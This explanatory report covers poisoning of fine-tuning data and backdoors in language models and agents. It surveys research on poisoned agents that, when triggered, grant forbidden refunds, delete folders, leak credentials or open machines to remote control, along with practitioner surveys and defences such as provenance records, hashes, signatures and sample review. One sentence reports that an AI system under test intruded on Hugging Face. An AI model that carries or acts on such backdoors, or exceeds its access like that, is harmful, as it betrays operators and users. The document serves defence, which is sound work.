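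Later training can also weaken a backdoor planted through pretraining data. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that researchers retrained models that Souly and colleagues had backdoored with 250 documents. Just 50 to 100 corrective examples made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 nearly removed it. But those examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so whoever writes them has to know the trigger.

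Ordinary training is a less dependable way to remove a backdoor. Anthropic found that a range of safety-training methods failed to remove one, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The 92% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was also measured on an agent after clean post-training. Fine-tuning is often the last training before release, and in those cases no later training could remove the poison it introduces.

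The clearest advantage the vendor's writer has over someone who poisons web data is knowing that this model will issue refunds, and under what policy. The web attacker doesn't know which companies will use the resulting model or what they will let it do, but can affect more products, because one poisoned base model can end up in every product that developers build on it.

The training itself costs little. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and is an advocate for the security company Semgrep, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026).

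The fullest account is in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when told to switch back. Ten examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the machine. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

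Ten poisoned examples is far fewer than most controlled experiments use. Antipov reports no success rate and doesn't mention any clean examples alongside the ten. If there were none, the result is weak evidence of what a vendor could do with ten examples among thousands. The flaw also seems to have appeared regularly without a trigger, which would make it a general shift in behaviour, not a backdoor in the strict sense. Paxton-Fear ran the training, so the experiment is closer to publishing a poisoned model than to slipping data into someone else's training data.

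### When the fine-tuned model can act

A poisoned agent can take harmful actions itself, in addition to misleading users as a poisoned chatbot can. In the test described earlier, the support agent paid refunds on 184 of 200 requests that contained the trigger. At an average refund of $60, the thief would collect $11,040 after writing 100 examples, which the vendor would also have paid for.

An attacker who backdoors an agent with wider permissions can steal data and credentials as well as money. Antipov also describes a model by David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, that stole data during drug-development tasks by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* demonstrated a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared,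 the model sent a project's credentials to the attacker. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a LoRA adapter to put a backdoor into five open models of different designs. These demonstrations, by people who work in security, show that such attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft researchers described in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that paper, measured how well such an attack works. The attacker in this study controls the whole training run and then publishes the model for others to download. The trigger sits in material the agent reads while it works, such as a file in a code repository, so the attacker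 never has to contact the victim.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned versions of such tasks. Depending on the experiment, the agent, when triggered, deleted its working folder, installed something that leaked every later command, or opened the machine to remote control. They tested the lowest poison rates only with the command leak.

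| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Above zero in some conditions | 0% |
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

If all 2,400 tasks count as clean examples, the rows correspond to at most 240, about 600 and about 1,200 poisoned examples. These counts are close to the thousand or so in *SilentCall*, and again suggest that poisoning an agent requires more examples than poisoning a chatbot.

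The attack also depended on poisoned examples whose written reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger. When Syros and colleagues removed that reasoning, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Someone reading the dataset would have had a good chance of noticing the reasoning, which is a serious problem for a dishonest vendor but not for an attacker who publishes only the finished model.

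Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary tasks, and a short round of reinforcement learning on such tasks repaired some of the damage. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on a test of command-line work, compared with 31.0% before any tampering, and the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the smaller model recovered to 40.9%, just short of its original 42.9%. The larger model's average scores stayed below the original on both tests, largely because more of its runs hit the time limit. A poisoned model can therefore score higher than the original, but Syros and colleagues didn't achieve this consistently.

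The attack's success rate also depended on the software around the model. It averaged 97% and 91% for the two models in Claude Code, the coding agent that produced the training examples, but only 37% and 63% in Codex. A team that runs a downloaded model inside its own software may therefore be harder to attack, but it still wouldn't be safe.

An agent can also do damage by failing to act. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. Their clean dataset had 1,000 invented alerts, 850 of them benign. To poison it, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign.

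| Training | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

The figures don't fully support Karlsen and Eilertsen's description of the result as a perfect backdoor in a model that looks far better than the untuned one. A program that labeled every alert benign would be right about 85% of the time on data with this mix, which is better than either poisoned model. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models dismissed malicious alerts from anyone but Alice, so the models may have become too lenient with everyone. Qwen also missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts after clean training, so the poison can account for only the other 29 percentage points.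 The scenario is still worrying, because a security team would have little reason to investigate alerts that its own tool had dismissed.

### The record of real attacks

In all of these cases, researchers planted the poison themselves. Separately, intruders have broken into Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written training data, and Hugging Face. Willison recounts that the Hugging Face intruder turned out to be a system that OpenAI was testing. However, breaking into a system or copying its data does not necessarily mean changing it.

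Model hubs also host ordinary malware, which attackers can hide in a model's files without poisoning any training data. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

Two older incidents come closer. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from Twitter conversations, within a day of launch, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay long predates today's language models, though, and it posted some of those messages only because users told it to repeat them. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. This incident shows that insiders do sabotage training, but ByteDance did not describe it as data poisoning.

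There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of someone poisoning the fine-tuning set of a language model in use, leaving aside practitioners' anonymous reports, which nobody else can check. It is hard to be sure there are none. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there was "no public evidence" by July 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned widely used open-source models. But thousands of people examine those finished models, and a company's private fine-tuning data gets no such scrutiny.

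Perhaps few people have tried. An attacker needs access to the fine-tuning set, then has to wait weeks or months while the team trains and releases the model. Cleaning may remove the poisoned examples, or the model may not learn the intended behaviour. A criminal with access to a company's storage can usually make money sooner by stealing what is there. Until recently, most fine-tuned models could do little except write text, so attackers also had less to gain.

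Few attacks would be on record if detection were poor, too. Microsoft stresses that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and Semgrep says there is no reliable way to test for a backdoor. Inspecting the data may not reveal the attack either. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, highlights research that built a poisoning dataset from 90 facts matching Hitler's biography, each harmless and none enough on its own to identify him. A company that found poisoned data would have little reason to announce it, and one that missed it might attribute the agent's bad decisions to ordinary model error.

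The malware on Hugging Face fits both explanations. Attackers may prefer malicious code because it works at once, or scanners may just be able to find code but not poison. But if attempts to poison fine-tuning data were common, some would have been clumsy enough to come to light without any special detection tool, as ByteDance's intern did. A vendor's writer would have confessed, a reviewer would have spotted a batch of absurd refunds, or a dispute would have reached court. The absence of even botched cases suggests that attacks have been rare so far. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because companies are now letting fine-tuned agents spend money and run commands.

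## Why fine-tuning teams often lack security expertise

A company that lets a fine-tuned agent spend money needs someone who understands how an attacker could corrupt the agent's training data. Surveys and interviews since 2020 suggest that most people who build machine-learning systems have been taught little about such attacks. However, none of these studies examined teams that fine-tune language models. Most took place before such work was common, and many participants worked on forecasting sales or classifying images.

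The closest evidence comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners. Nearly half (48.1%) said they fine-tuned third-party models, though not necessarily language models. The survey found no significant link between using pre-trained models and knowing about AI security, so it gives no reason to think that people who fine-tune know more or less about security than other practitioners.

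### What practitioners know

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them. In an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Although 22 of these were in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, only five reported a working knowledge of the subject. Nearly nine in ten lacked the right tools to secure their models (the paper gives both 25 of 28 and 22 of 25). Ten organisations said data poisoning would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack.

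In 2020, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. The survey described four attacks, including poisoning, and 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. About two-thirds said it was important to secure their models, but those who rated security as more important did not know more about how to achieve it.

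*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, but only 34.5% said so about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% claimed knowledge of all three.

Practitioners also misunderstand the attacks they have heard of. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse et al., 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups. One took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software library. Another thought that a poisoner would have to break into Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker could submit bad data as a user.

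*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers hired through a freelancing site. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

The newest and smallest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about these attacks was associated with a background in security, but not significantly with one in machine learning. The evidence is thin because ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison, and the machine learning result only just missed significance (p = 0.056).

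These samples are all small or made up of volunteers, and most of the answers are self-reported. The bias probably makes practitioners seem to know more about security than they do. Boenisch and colleagues told people that their survey was about security, which may have attracted those already interested. Nine people declined to take part in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by not mentioning security when they recruited. However, practitioners may have learned a good deal since 2023, and these studies can't show whether they have.

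### Where the gap comes from

Practitioners mostly learn what a project, employer or degree requires, and Mink and colleagues found that these requirements almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the topic of model attacks at university, and each could name a threat but not describe a specific defence. Only one participant, a defence contractor, had assigned work that explicitly included such attacks.

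Boenisch and colleagues found that awareness rose with years of machine-learning work but not with degree level. Only 30% of their respondents had learned about the security or privacy of machine-learning systems at university, while most had learned through practice or on their own.

Many also assume that security is someone else's job. Participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues assigned it to security staff, the IT department, web developers or the company's owner. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of all sizes where nobody was responsible for model security. Others rely on their cloud provider. One respondent, who trained models on Google's and Amazon's services, wrote, "I hope their default security support is enough to protect my models and data."

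A company's security staff may not be able to supply the missing expertise. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine-learning libraries to be safe against these attacks, perhaps because large companies publish them. Security staff are used to looking for stolen passwords, malicious software and network intruders. The support firm's vendor has a valid login and delivers a file in the agreed format, so those checks would miss the 100 poisoned examples.

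Language models are new to many security teams too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examines how staff in security operations centres, who monitor companies' systems for attacks, view the use of language models in their work. The researchers caution that some of the problems staff described may reflect an incomplete understanding of the models. They also suspect that the staff who volunteered were more interested in language models than most of their colleagues.

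Security teams and data scientists could explain the risk to each other, but they often don't talk. One manager told Mink and colleagues that the security team had never worked on a project with the manager's team. Data scientists did not know how other teams had collected their data, and some considered it safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

Finally, employers mostly judge the work by how well the model does its task. Of 14 start-up employees who told Bieringer and colleagues what was on their company's checklist for AI projects, 13 listed performance and six listed security. A team that looks only at performance can easily approve a poisoned model. For example, the poisoned alert classifiers that Karlsen and Eilertsen trained seemed to have improved but consistently dismissed real alerts from one user. Deadlines add to the problem. One participant in Mink and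 colleagues' study said that short projects left no time or energy for defences.

These explanations come largely from what practitioners said about their own jobs, and the studies do not show how much each one contributes.

### Fine-tuning without a machine-learning team

Managed services and coding agents now let people with no background in machine learning fine-tune a model. A head of customer support could upload a file of examples to a managed service, pick a base model and start training without an engineer.

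The provider secures its own machines and may screen the file for plainly harmful content, but the poisoned replies are polite messages that grant refunds, much like thousands of legitimate ones. Only someone who knows the support firm's refund policy can tell that they are wrong. The provider doesn't know the policy, so the firm cannot leave this check to the provider.

Cloud companies normally specify which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with developers of AI systems, who often leave security to the model, through vague instructions, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. The paper concludes that the ways to attack AI agents have expanded beyond typical developers' expertise.

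Coding agents remove another barrier, because they can write the programs that collect, clean and upload the data. But according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), developers often have to ask for specific protections, such as a particular way of storing passwords, to get secure code, and most lack the experience to know what to ask for. The paper did not study fine-tuning, but the same problem probably arises there. Someone who has never thought about who can edit a shared folder is unlikely to ask an agent to restrict access, and the training will run normally without that restriction.

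These tools could also make up for some of the missing expertise. Many of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted defences built into the libraries and platforms they already used. A service that recorded who supplied each file and required a second person's approval would protect a beginner who had never heard of poisoning.

### How much effort is reasonable

The 2024 paper by Grosse and colleagues is the best argument against spending too much on this. In their survey, 71.6% of practitioners said third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Just 4.7% said outsiders could reach both the training data and the finished model's inputs, which an attacker needs in order to plant a backdoor and trigger it. Researchers usually assume far more access. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 had the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training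 data.

That last comparison is less reassuring for language models because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. An attacker with very limited access could supply the 100 poisoned examples in the support firm's dataset.

About 42% of the respondents who said that outsiders couldn't access their training data still took some of it from public sources, so "closed" data may be less closed than it sounds. The questionnaire counted employees and clients as part of the company, so the figures for third parties exclude them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher, because they could ask only about routes that practitioners knew of. Li and colleagues say that organisations typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for instruction data, and that these contributions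 are hard to vet.

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, an anonymous respondent reported that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Nobody has confirmed the story, and it was one of only two reports of poisoning among 139 respondents. But it is especially relevant to the support firm because these workers had the same kind of access as the vendor's writers and a motive that a firm could easily overlook.

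Even so, the firm should keep its spending in proportion to what it could lose. In the earlier test, the thief collected $11,040. A real thief might take ten times as much before anyone noticed. If the chance of that in a given year were 2%, which is only a guess, the expected loss would be about $2,200 a year. That would pay for a few days of an engineer's time, but not for the three or four specialists, at millions of dollars a year, that the defence contractor in Mink and colleagues' study thought a proper defence required. The expected loss would be much larger for an agent that could move large amounts of money or run commands on the company's servers.

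With a few days' work, a team can restrict who edits the data, record where it came from and have a second person check it. These measures are also the most familiar. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, access control and tracking the origin of data were among the defences practitioners had most often put in place.

Training the whole team in security is probably not the best use of its time. Grosse and colleagues (2024) found no significant link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how tightly they restricted access to their data and models. Perhaps the people who knew about the risks lacked the authority to act on them. If so, giving specific people clear security duties should help more than more training.

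### Who should do what at the support firm

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that responsibility for defences often falls to several teams, including data engineers, model trainers, security staff and compliance officers. A small firm won't have all of these teams, but it can divide the work among its existing staff. The following arrangement is a suggestion based on the causes above, and none of the studies tested it.

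| Duty | Person | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the data | Head of customer support | Chooses the sources and answers for whether the examples follow company policy |
| Approving changes | Senior support agent | Accepts or rejects each delivery and every later edit |
| Running the systems | Machine-learning engineer | Manages storage and training, and cannot approve changes to the data |
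| Testing the model | Engineer from another team | Writes and runs the tests without help from whoever trained the model |
| Stopping a release | Finance manager | Can block the launch and answers for the money the agent pays out |

Two of the five duties go to support staff because they know the refund policy. An engineer could read all 100 poisoned examples and see only good customer service. Support staff may not realise that a few dozen bad examples matter, so the engineer should explain this before they start. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies appoint people within machine-learning teams to speak up for security, and the engineer could take that role too.

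Nobody should approve their own work. If an engineer can edit the data, approve the edit and choose the tests, one dishonest or careless person could get a poisoned model to customers. A coding agent working under the engineer's login should not be able to approve changes either.

If the firm uses a managed service, the provider takes over the training but none of the other four duties. If only three people are available, the head of support could own the data and test the model, the engineer could run the systems, and the finance manager could approve changes and stop a release. The finance manager would need someone from support to explain the policy, but would still be independent of the people who prepared the data.

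The power to stop a release should be put in writing and given to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. Otherwise, a tester who finds a problem may have nobody to report it to except the people who most want to launch.

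## Controlling where the data comes from and who can change it

Dividing duties helps only if the model trains on the same file that one person approved. The firm therefore needs a record of provenance (where each example came from, who changed it and when) and a way to detect unapproved changes. Software teams have long kept similar records of their code. Keeping such records for 10,000 examples takes little effort, but they don't show whether an example is harmful.

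### From a list of sources to an approved version

1. List every source, including internal ones. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a free guide to AI security from a software-security nonprofit, counts other departments of the same organisation as suppliers.
2. Give each source a trust level, based on who can write or edit its material and not on how good the examples look. The firm's own tickets deserve a middle level, since customers wrote part of them, and the other three sources a low one. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the least trusted material.
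3. Record the provenance of each example: an identifier, the source, the author, the date of arrival and any later edits. A number can stand in for the name of a vendor's writer. If nobody knows where an example came from, the record should state that, as NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends.
4. Freeze a version. From then on nobody edits the files in place, and every correction produces a new version.
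5. Compute a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. The head of customer support, who owns the data, signs the list of hashes.
6. Have a second person approve the version and every later change. At the support firm this is the senior support agent, who compares the new version with the last approved one, reads whatever differs and adds a second signature.
7. Train only on the approved version. The training program recomputes the hashes, checks both signatures and stops if anything fails to match.

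If one of the vendor's writers produced all the poison and the firm later finds a few bad refunds, it can use the writer's number in each example's record to find the other examples by the same person. Without the numbers, it has to reread or discard all 2,000 examples. A busy team will be tempted to skip these records because they have no visible use until something goes wrong.

Records protect the pipeline only if something acts on them. OWASP warns that an AI bill of materials, a formal inventory of a system's data and models, "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate". In this procedure, the gate is the check that stops the training program.

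### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in one reply gives an unrelated hash. There are 2^256 possible hashes (about 10^77), so nobody can realistically produce a second file with the same hash. If a file's hash today matches the one recorded at approval, the file has not changed.

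This works only if an attacker can't also replace the recorded hash. Someone who can write to the storage folder may be able to edit both the examples and the list of hashes beside them. Digitally signing the list makes such changes detectable. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a signature for that particular file, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check that the signature and file belong together. An intruder who changes the list breaks the signature and can't make a new one without the private key.

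A valid signature shows that somebody with the signer's key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer read it or that its contents are harmless. If a dishonest writer puts poisoned examples in the delivery before the vendor signs it, the poisoned file will pass every later signature and hash check.

The history of changes needs protection too, or an intruder could alter an example and then delete the entry that recorded it. One solution is an append-only record, to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any. Each entry can include the hash of the one before:

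hash of entry = H(hash of previous entry + contents of this entry)

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which breaks the link to every later entry. Someone who controls the whole record could still rebuild the chain from that entry onward, so the firm should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, for example with the finance manager.

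### What security agencies and standards bodies ask for

The fullest official advice on these measures is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask organisations to digitally sign the original version of a dataset, and ask whoever revises it to sign the revision. They explicitly include data for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback. They say the signatures should be ones that a future quantum computer could not forge.

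They also ask for a signed provenance database with an append-only record of changes. Before taking in a dataset, an organisation should check it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign it on arrival. When a training run opens the database, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, it should abort the run and search the whole database for changes.

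The agencies urge buyers to "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to provide a formal certificate that their systems contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance because it covers only the compromised data a supplier knows about. The support firm's vendor could honestly sign one because it doesn't know that it delivered 100 poisoned examples.

The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few, and OWASP gives nearly the same advice. This fits poorly with what Souly and colleagues later found about dilution.

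NIST's 2024 document extends its general framework for secure software to AI and adds the practice of confirming the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025), counts a business that adapts someone else's model as a developer, so its requirements for developers would apply to the support firm. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published standard 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026.

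| Source | Where it names fine-tuning | Where it stays general |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Signing datasets and their revisions | Append-only record, checks on arrival, supplier certificates |
| OWASP | Recording fine-tuning details and adapters | Hash checks, contracts, supplier assessment |
| NIST | Checking integrity and provenance before use, preventing unauthorised changes | How to carry out these checks |
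| ETSI | Documenting the sources of fine-tuning data and feedback | Version control and audit trails |
| ISO/IEC | Not mentioned in the abstract | Data poisoning, protection of training data |

ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for model components they share, but not for datasets. For public data, it recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, so that a developer who hears of a poisoning attack can tell whether it affected their data. The abstract of the new ISO standard, *ISO/IEC 27090*, stresses that established cybersecurity practices remain essential.

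More specific rules are coming, but slowly. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of proposed security controls for fine-tuning, including provenance, integrity and change control. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves generative AI to a later volume. NIST planned a public draft by mid-2026, but on 20 October the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the outline.

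According to the National Law Review, another NIST draft, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill, et al., 2025), extends supplier checks to data provenance and integrity. A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 5181, covers provenance for data of all kinds. It had a final draft by July (ISO/IEC, 2026), and OWASP expects it to fill a gap in the existing ISO security controls.

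The support firm needn't wait for any of these. The NSA and its partners wrote mainly for organisations such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but a small firm can get much of the same protection by storing its data in a folder that few people can write to and keeping a signed list of the files' hashes.

### When data changes after the check

A dataset can change after a reviewer approves it and before the firm trains on it. This happens easily with public hubs, because training code often fetches a dataset by its address, which leads to whatever the owner published most recently. The owner, or an intruder with the owner's login, can therefore add poisoned examples after the review.

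Pinning a revision closes this gap. Hugging Face keeps each dataset's history and gives every revision an identifier calculated from its contents and history. Code that loads a dataset by this identifier gets the same files every time, whereas code that uses only the dataset's name gets the newest ones. A label such as "v2" is weaker because the owner can move it to another revision. The firm should also keep its own copy in case the owner deletes the dataset.

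Pinning doesn't protect a dataset of links, because the list can stay the same while the pages behind it change. The NSA and its partners describe an attack called split-view poisoning, in which someone buys expired web domains that a dataset still links to and replaces the content there. For many large datasets, buying enough domains for the attack would cost about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. The NSA and its partners advise publishers to list a hash for every item, and users to discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

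The firm's own scripts may also change the data after the approver has read it, by removing duplicates, masking customers' names and converting the examples to another format. It is safer to run these scripts before approval and then hash the exact file that the training program will read. OWASP suggests verifying data when a program reads it, which leaves an intruder little time to swap the file after the check.

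### Vendors, AI models and customers as suppliers

OWASP suggests that contracts cover provenance, security practices and liability for compromised or misrepresented data. The most useful clause for the support firm would require the vendor to label each example with its writer's ID number and keep the list that links numbers to people. The firm could also ask for signed deliveries and for notice whenever the vendor subcontracts work or its writers use an AI model.

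Such terms help mainly after an attack, when they may let the firm recover the stolen refunds and identify the writer responsible. They don't keep poisoned data out of a delivery. A vendor can also make false claims about who wrote what, and OWASP lists false or incomplete provenance claims among the limits of this approach.

For the 1,500 generated examples, the record should name the exact version of the model that wrote them, the prompts, the settings and the date. It should include any tickets or documents that the firm pasted into the prompts, since an attacker may have written those. The firm also has to keep the outputs, because a provider can update a hosted model without notice, and the same prompt may then produce something different. The record should also note whether the generating model is related to the base model, because subliminal learning can pass a habit between copies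 of the same model.

Customer feedback needs the same treatment if the firm later retrains on it. The NSA and its partners want feedback to meet the security standards for training data, and ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to feedback. The firm should collect conversations and ratings in batches and approve each batch like a new delivery, because sending them straight into training would bypass the approver.

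Recording the account behind each example also lets the firm limit how many come from one customer. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 100 examples has to open 20 accounts. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. OWASP cites fake accounts as one way attackers feed false data into training.

### The base model is an input too

The list of sources should also include the downloaded model. The firm should pin the model's revision and record its publisher and the hash of every file needed to run it. These files include the settings and the tokenizer files, which control how the software splits text into tokens. OWASP warns that a change to any of them can introduce malicious behaviour.

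A matching hash shows only that the firm has the model the publisher released, and the publisher may be the attacker. In *Watch Your Steps* (ICLR 2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues prepared models that seemed safe when downloaded but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker did not need to know which data the user would choose.

They fine-tuned these models for 2,000 steps on each of four ordinary public datasets. In one test, the hidden behaviour was a loss of safeguards. The table gives the share of harmful requests that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered.

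| Stage | Ordinary model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| After training on general instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| After training on code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| After training on mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| After training on medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the ordinary model's safeguards, so the tampering explains only part of each increase. An advertising test gives a cleaner comparison, because the ordinary models almost never showed the behaviour. Before fine-tuning, a tampered version of Microsoft's Phi-2 used the word "McDonald" in 0.3% of its answers. After fine-tuning, that share rose to between 44% and 65% when the new data was code, mathematics or medical questions, but to only 0.6% when it was general instructions. The rate of a third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, reached 25% at most.

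Gloaguen and colleagues report mixed results on how well the attack withstands the user's choices, although they call it "remarkably robust" to them. In the advertising test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using low-rank adapters instead of training every parameter cut the advertising rate from 43.6% to 8.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, and from 12.7% to 0.2% after fine-tuning on code. Lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 reduced advertising about as much, and raising the learning rate to 0.0001 nearly eliminated advertising after fine-tuning on medical data. They tested no model above 3 billion parameters, because preparing a model for the attack takes far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the attack would work on the firm's 8-billion-parameter model.

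Even so, the firm has reason to prefer a publisher with a reputation to lose. It should also test the model after fine-tuning rather than rely on the original model's safety scores. ETSI requires developers to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, but testing the model as downloaded would have missed all three behaviours. Gloaguen and colleagues saw the hidden behaviour emerge within a few hundred training steps, and the firm's run is of similar length, at 313 steps.

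### A manifest for the support agent

A manifest is a file that lists everything that goes into a training run. The firm's could look like this, with invented hashes cut to their first four characters:

| Input | Examples | Origin | Trust | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 6,000 | Export date, staff and customer numbers | Middle | 91c4 |
| Vendor's examples | 2,000 | Delivery number, writers 1 to 20 | Low | 5e0b |
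| Generated examples | 1,500 | Model version, prompts, settings | Low | c27d |
| Public hub | 500 | Dataset name, pinned revision | Low | 08b9 |
| Base model | – | Publisher, pinned revision | Middle | e63a |

The head of customer support and the senior support agent both sign the manifest, and their signatures cover all five inputs. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest to match invalidates the signatures.

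Suppose the vendor's delivery was clean, but two days after approval, someone with access to the storage folder rewrites 100 replies so that they grant forbidden refunds. The file keeps its name and still contains 2,000 examples. When the engineer starts the training run, the program computes a hash beginning d7f2 for the vendor's file, finds 5e0b in the manifest and stops. The other four hashes match, so the engineer knows that only the vendor's file has changed. The firm can compare it with the frozen copy to find the 100 altered replies and their original wording.

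The firm can't tell from the mismatch who made the change or why, since a colleague correcting some spelling would also have caused one. It may be able to find the account in the storage system's logs. Both people would have to sign again before the engineer could put the new hash in the manifest, even with a deadline close. The firm should either restore the frozen copy or send the altered replies to the senior support agent as a proposed new version.

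In the firm's actual case, the 100 poisoned examples were already in the file when the vendor delivered it, so every hash would match and both signatures would be valid. Training would go ahead unless the senior support agent noticed the forbidden refunds while reading the examples.

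## Reviewing the dataset for poisoned examples

Finding poison that was already in a dataset when it arrived requires examining the examples, either by reading them or by using software to pick out the ones most worth reading. Reading a sample can easily miss a small number of poisoned examples. Automated filters catch nearly all of some kinds of poison and almost none of others.

### How many examples to read

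Suppose the senior support agent reads a random 300 of the 10,000 examples. The first is clean with a probability of 9,900/10,000. If it is, the second is clean with a probability of 9,899/9,999, and so on. Multiplying the 300 fractions gives the chance that the sample contains no poison. The fractions hardly change from one draw to the next, so a simpler formula comes very close:

chance of drawing no poisoned example ≈ (1 − K/N)^n

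N is the number of examples in the pool, K is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the sample size. For the support firm, 0.99^300 is 0.049, so a sample of 300 misses all 100 poisoned examples about 5% of the time. The table gives the exact probability of missing every poisoned example when they all came from the vendor.

| Poisoned examples | 300 from the whole dataset | 60 from the vendor's 2,000 | 300 from the vendor's 2,000 |
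|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 22% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 74% | 74% | 20% |

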